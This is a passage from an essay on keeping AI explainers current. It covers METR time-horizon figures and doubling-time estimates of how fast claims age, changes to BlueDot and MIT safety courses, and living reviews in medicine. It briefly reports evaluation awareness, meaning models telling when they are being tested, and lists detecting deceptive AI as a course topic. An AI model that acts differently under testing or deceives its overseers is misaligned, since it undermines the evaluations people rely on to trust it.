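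Two studies from November 2026 support the same distinction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

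An editor who only replaced "half an hour" with "26.7 hours" would therefore bring the explainer up to date but still mislead readers. A better sentence, which would also stay accurate for longer than either number, would say that AI can now complete some checkable software tasks that take people many hours, but still does worse on work that needs judgement.

### How old can a figure get?

If an ability doubles at a steady rate, an editor can estimate in advance how wrong an old figure will become:

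Error factor = 2^(age of the evidence ÷ doubling time)

If writers stop collecting evidence two months before publication and replace the edition a year later, its evidence is 14 months old by then. Cotra puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or roughly one every seven months. At that rate, the true figure would be four times the printed one. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which would make it 11 times the printed one. If the writers instead published an update every four months with evidence one month old, the printed figure would never be more than five months old, and the true figure would stay below 2.5 times the printed one at either rate.

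Bengio and colleagues also printed the previous year's figure, which gave readers a rough way to make this correction themselves. The figure had more than tripled in a year, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, so a reader in December 2026 might have guessed about an hour and a half. That would still have been too low on METR's measure, but much closer than half an hour.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI to achieve, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The rise that Bengio and colleagues reported was largely within the easier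 range, and the progress that came too late for them to include was in the harder range.

More frequent updates also bring in more noise. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test included few very long tasks. In May, METR added a warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. An editor who reported each new estimate as a breakthrough would sometimes be reporting random variation. The chart can also lag behind new models. In August 2026, the latest entry in METR's log was three months old, and METR listed three recent models it had not yet measured.

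### New facts and new starting points

The changes described so far reflect new facts, which a sceptic and a worried researcher could both accept. Editors also change which position they treat as standard. In 2025, for example, BlueDot started asserting a claim it used to attribute to someone and stopped discussing a question it used to treat as open.

BlueDot Impact's old *AI Alignment Course* covered one problem, how to build AI systems aligned with people's intentions. BlueDot told applicants that the problem still had open questions and offered them space to evaluate and debate the ideas. After OpenAI announced o3, a model that set records in coding, mathematics and general reasoning, BlueDot concluded that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming. Its staff interviewed more than 50 experts and designed a new set of courses around "defence in depth", the principle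 of using several independent safeguards so that people are still protected if one fails.

BlueDot proposed five layers of defence:

- Prevent people from training unacceptably dangerous AI models.
- Detect dangerous abilities before they cause harm.
- Constrain what dangerous systems can do, partly through alignment.
- Make society better able to withstand attacks that use AI.
- Help people adapt to an economy transformed by AI.

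The o3 results were a new fact, but the new framework is a judgement about what follows from them. It moved alignment from the subject of the whole course to part of one of five layers. BlueDot also wrote that people should accept these layers as necessary and debate "how thick each one should be". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favour resilience over restricting the technology, might well want to debate whether the first layer is necessary.

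BlueDot's interviews were unlikely to turn up such objections. It chose the experts from the AI safety community and asked how soon they expected AI capable of posing major risks. Someone who doubts that AI will pose any could answer only by rejecting the question's premise. The experts did disagree about strategy, with views ranging from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training in a more resilient society.

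BlueDot explained its reasons in public, which few editors do. Its announcement describes the old approach, the new one and the evidence that prompted the change, but a newcomer who goes straight to the *AGI Strategy* course page sees only the new approach. It is even harder to notice that BlueDot later added a part on objections, because a reader would have to compare outlines from different months.

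The two 2026 syllabuses from the student group at MIT make that comparison easy. MIT AI Alignment links its summer syllabus to the spring one, and seven of the nine entries are identical. In the other two, the organisers made these changes:

| Entry | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening week | Called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" | Called "Trends & Timelines", with the same description |
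| Interpretability and evaluations | Tests of what models can do and tend to do; alignment auditing | Natural language autoencoders; evaluation awareness; detecting deceptive AI |

Natural language autoencoders are a new technique for turning a model's internal activity into text. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common. Adding either topic brings the course up to date.

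The summer title "Detecting deceptive AI" is more ambiguous. In spring, MIT AI Alignment planned to teach how to measure a model's tendencies, which might include deception. The new title implies that there is deception to detect. Recent experiments may justify that, or the organisers may just have wanted a more concrete title. The opening week's new title, by contrast, no longer implies that AI will be transformative. Without an explanation from the organisers, readers can't tell whether either title reflects a change of mind.

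The International AI Safety Report has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues begin the February edition by listing seven developments since January 2025, including better performance in mathematics and more evidence of real cyberattacks. They also state that they have narrowed the report's scope. But the list doesn't mention that they reworded their summary of expert views on loss of control, which no longer presents people who think it likely as a separate group.

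### How medicine keeps reviews up to date

Doctors have a similar problem with systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a question and combine the results. Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 such reviews in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007). They counted a review as due for an update if new studies changed its conclusions in an important way, changed whether a result was statistically significant, or changed the size of an effect by at least half. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed an update within two years, and 7% were already out of date when they were published.

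By the same standard, Bengio and colleagues' half-hour figure would be out of date once the true figure reached 45 minutes. That would take about four months if the figure doubles every seven months, and just over two if it doubles every four. Their evidence ended two months before publication, so the claim may have been nearly due for an update when it came out.

Some medical researchers now keep their reviews "living" by continually searching for new studies and adding them as they appear. In *Living systematic review* (2017), Elliott, Synnot and colleagues give three conditions that make the extra work worthwhile: the question matters for decisions, the existing evidence leaves real uncertainty, and new studies are likely to change the answer. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work meet all three conditions, while an explanation of what a neural network is meets none.

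A living review's team usually decides in advance how often to search for new evidence, often monthly, and what kind of evidence will trigger a new version. If a search finds nothing important, the team can record that it looked and leave the conclusions alone. Readers then know that the old text is still current, which they couldn't learn from a "last updated" date.

Most updates don't change a review's conclusions. *Investing in updating* (French and colleagues, 2005) examined 254 updated reviews from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, and found that the conclusions had changed in only 23, or 9%. At least in medicine, this supports checking reviews often but rewriting them only rarely.

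Checking data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it works. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% after five tests on accumulating data and 19% after ten. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. Editors of AI explainers could similarly wait for a second measurement before changing a conclusion, though with a doubling time of four months they couldn't wait long.

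*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, by Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, shows the strengths and limits of the format. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models from 27 studies. A note at the top of each later version gave its number and the date of the original, and the journal kept the earlier versions for comparison. The fourth and last update, in 2022, covered 412 studies. By then the researchers were struggling to keep up, and the update included studies only up to February 2021. Their main conclusion had barely changed, since they still judged most of the models too unreliable to use.

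### What AI explainers have borrowed

AI explainers already have several features of living reviews, though no single explainer seems to combine them all. Bengio's panel publishes numbered editions, shorter updates and a list of new developments. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, but a newcomer would have to search thousands of small edits to find one important change of wording. MIT AI Alignment keeps its old syllabus online, and BlueDot published its reasons for rebuilding its courses.

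METR's page comes closest. Its log gives a date for each new model, and readers can switch between the current results and those from the original method. The log also records that METR corrected a measurement mistake on 3 March 2026, a month after Bengio and colleagues' report came out. Someone who has only the report can't tell whether the correction affects the half-hour figure.

Explainers lack review triggers that editors announce in advance. An FAQ's writers could promise to review their answer on timelines whenever a new survey of AI researchers appears, or whenever the longest 80% time horizon METR has measured doubles. They could also promise to add a dated note whenever they start to state as fact a claim they used to attribute to one side. Sceptics could then hold them to these promises. Keeping the promises takes work, and a volunteer team might reasonably prefer to spend that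 time writing, especially now that software can draft the updates.

Researchers could find out which formats keep up best by repeating Shojania and colleagues' study with AI explainers. They would choose 100 checkable claims from each type of explainer on the same day, then look every month for evidence that contradicted a claim or changed its figure by at least half. They should record separately how long each claim lasted and how long the editors took to correct it. Time to correction is the fairer way to compare formats, because a claim about coding will expire sooner than one about game theory however good the editors are.

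An experiment could test whether version histories help readers. Participants would read a ten-month-old claim about AI in one of three forms, with the figure alone, the figure and its date, or the figure, its date and the previous year's figure. They would then estimate what AI can do today. Editors should print the earlier figure if people who saw it came closest to the latest measurement, and leave it out if those people extrapolated too far and did worse than people who saw only the figure and its date.

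A second group could read a page on which the editors had changed one fact and one position. Some of them would also see a short note explaining each change. Researchers would ask everyone in the group which change the editors had to make because of new evidence. The notes would be worth including if they helped people answer correctly without making them distrust the whole page.
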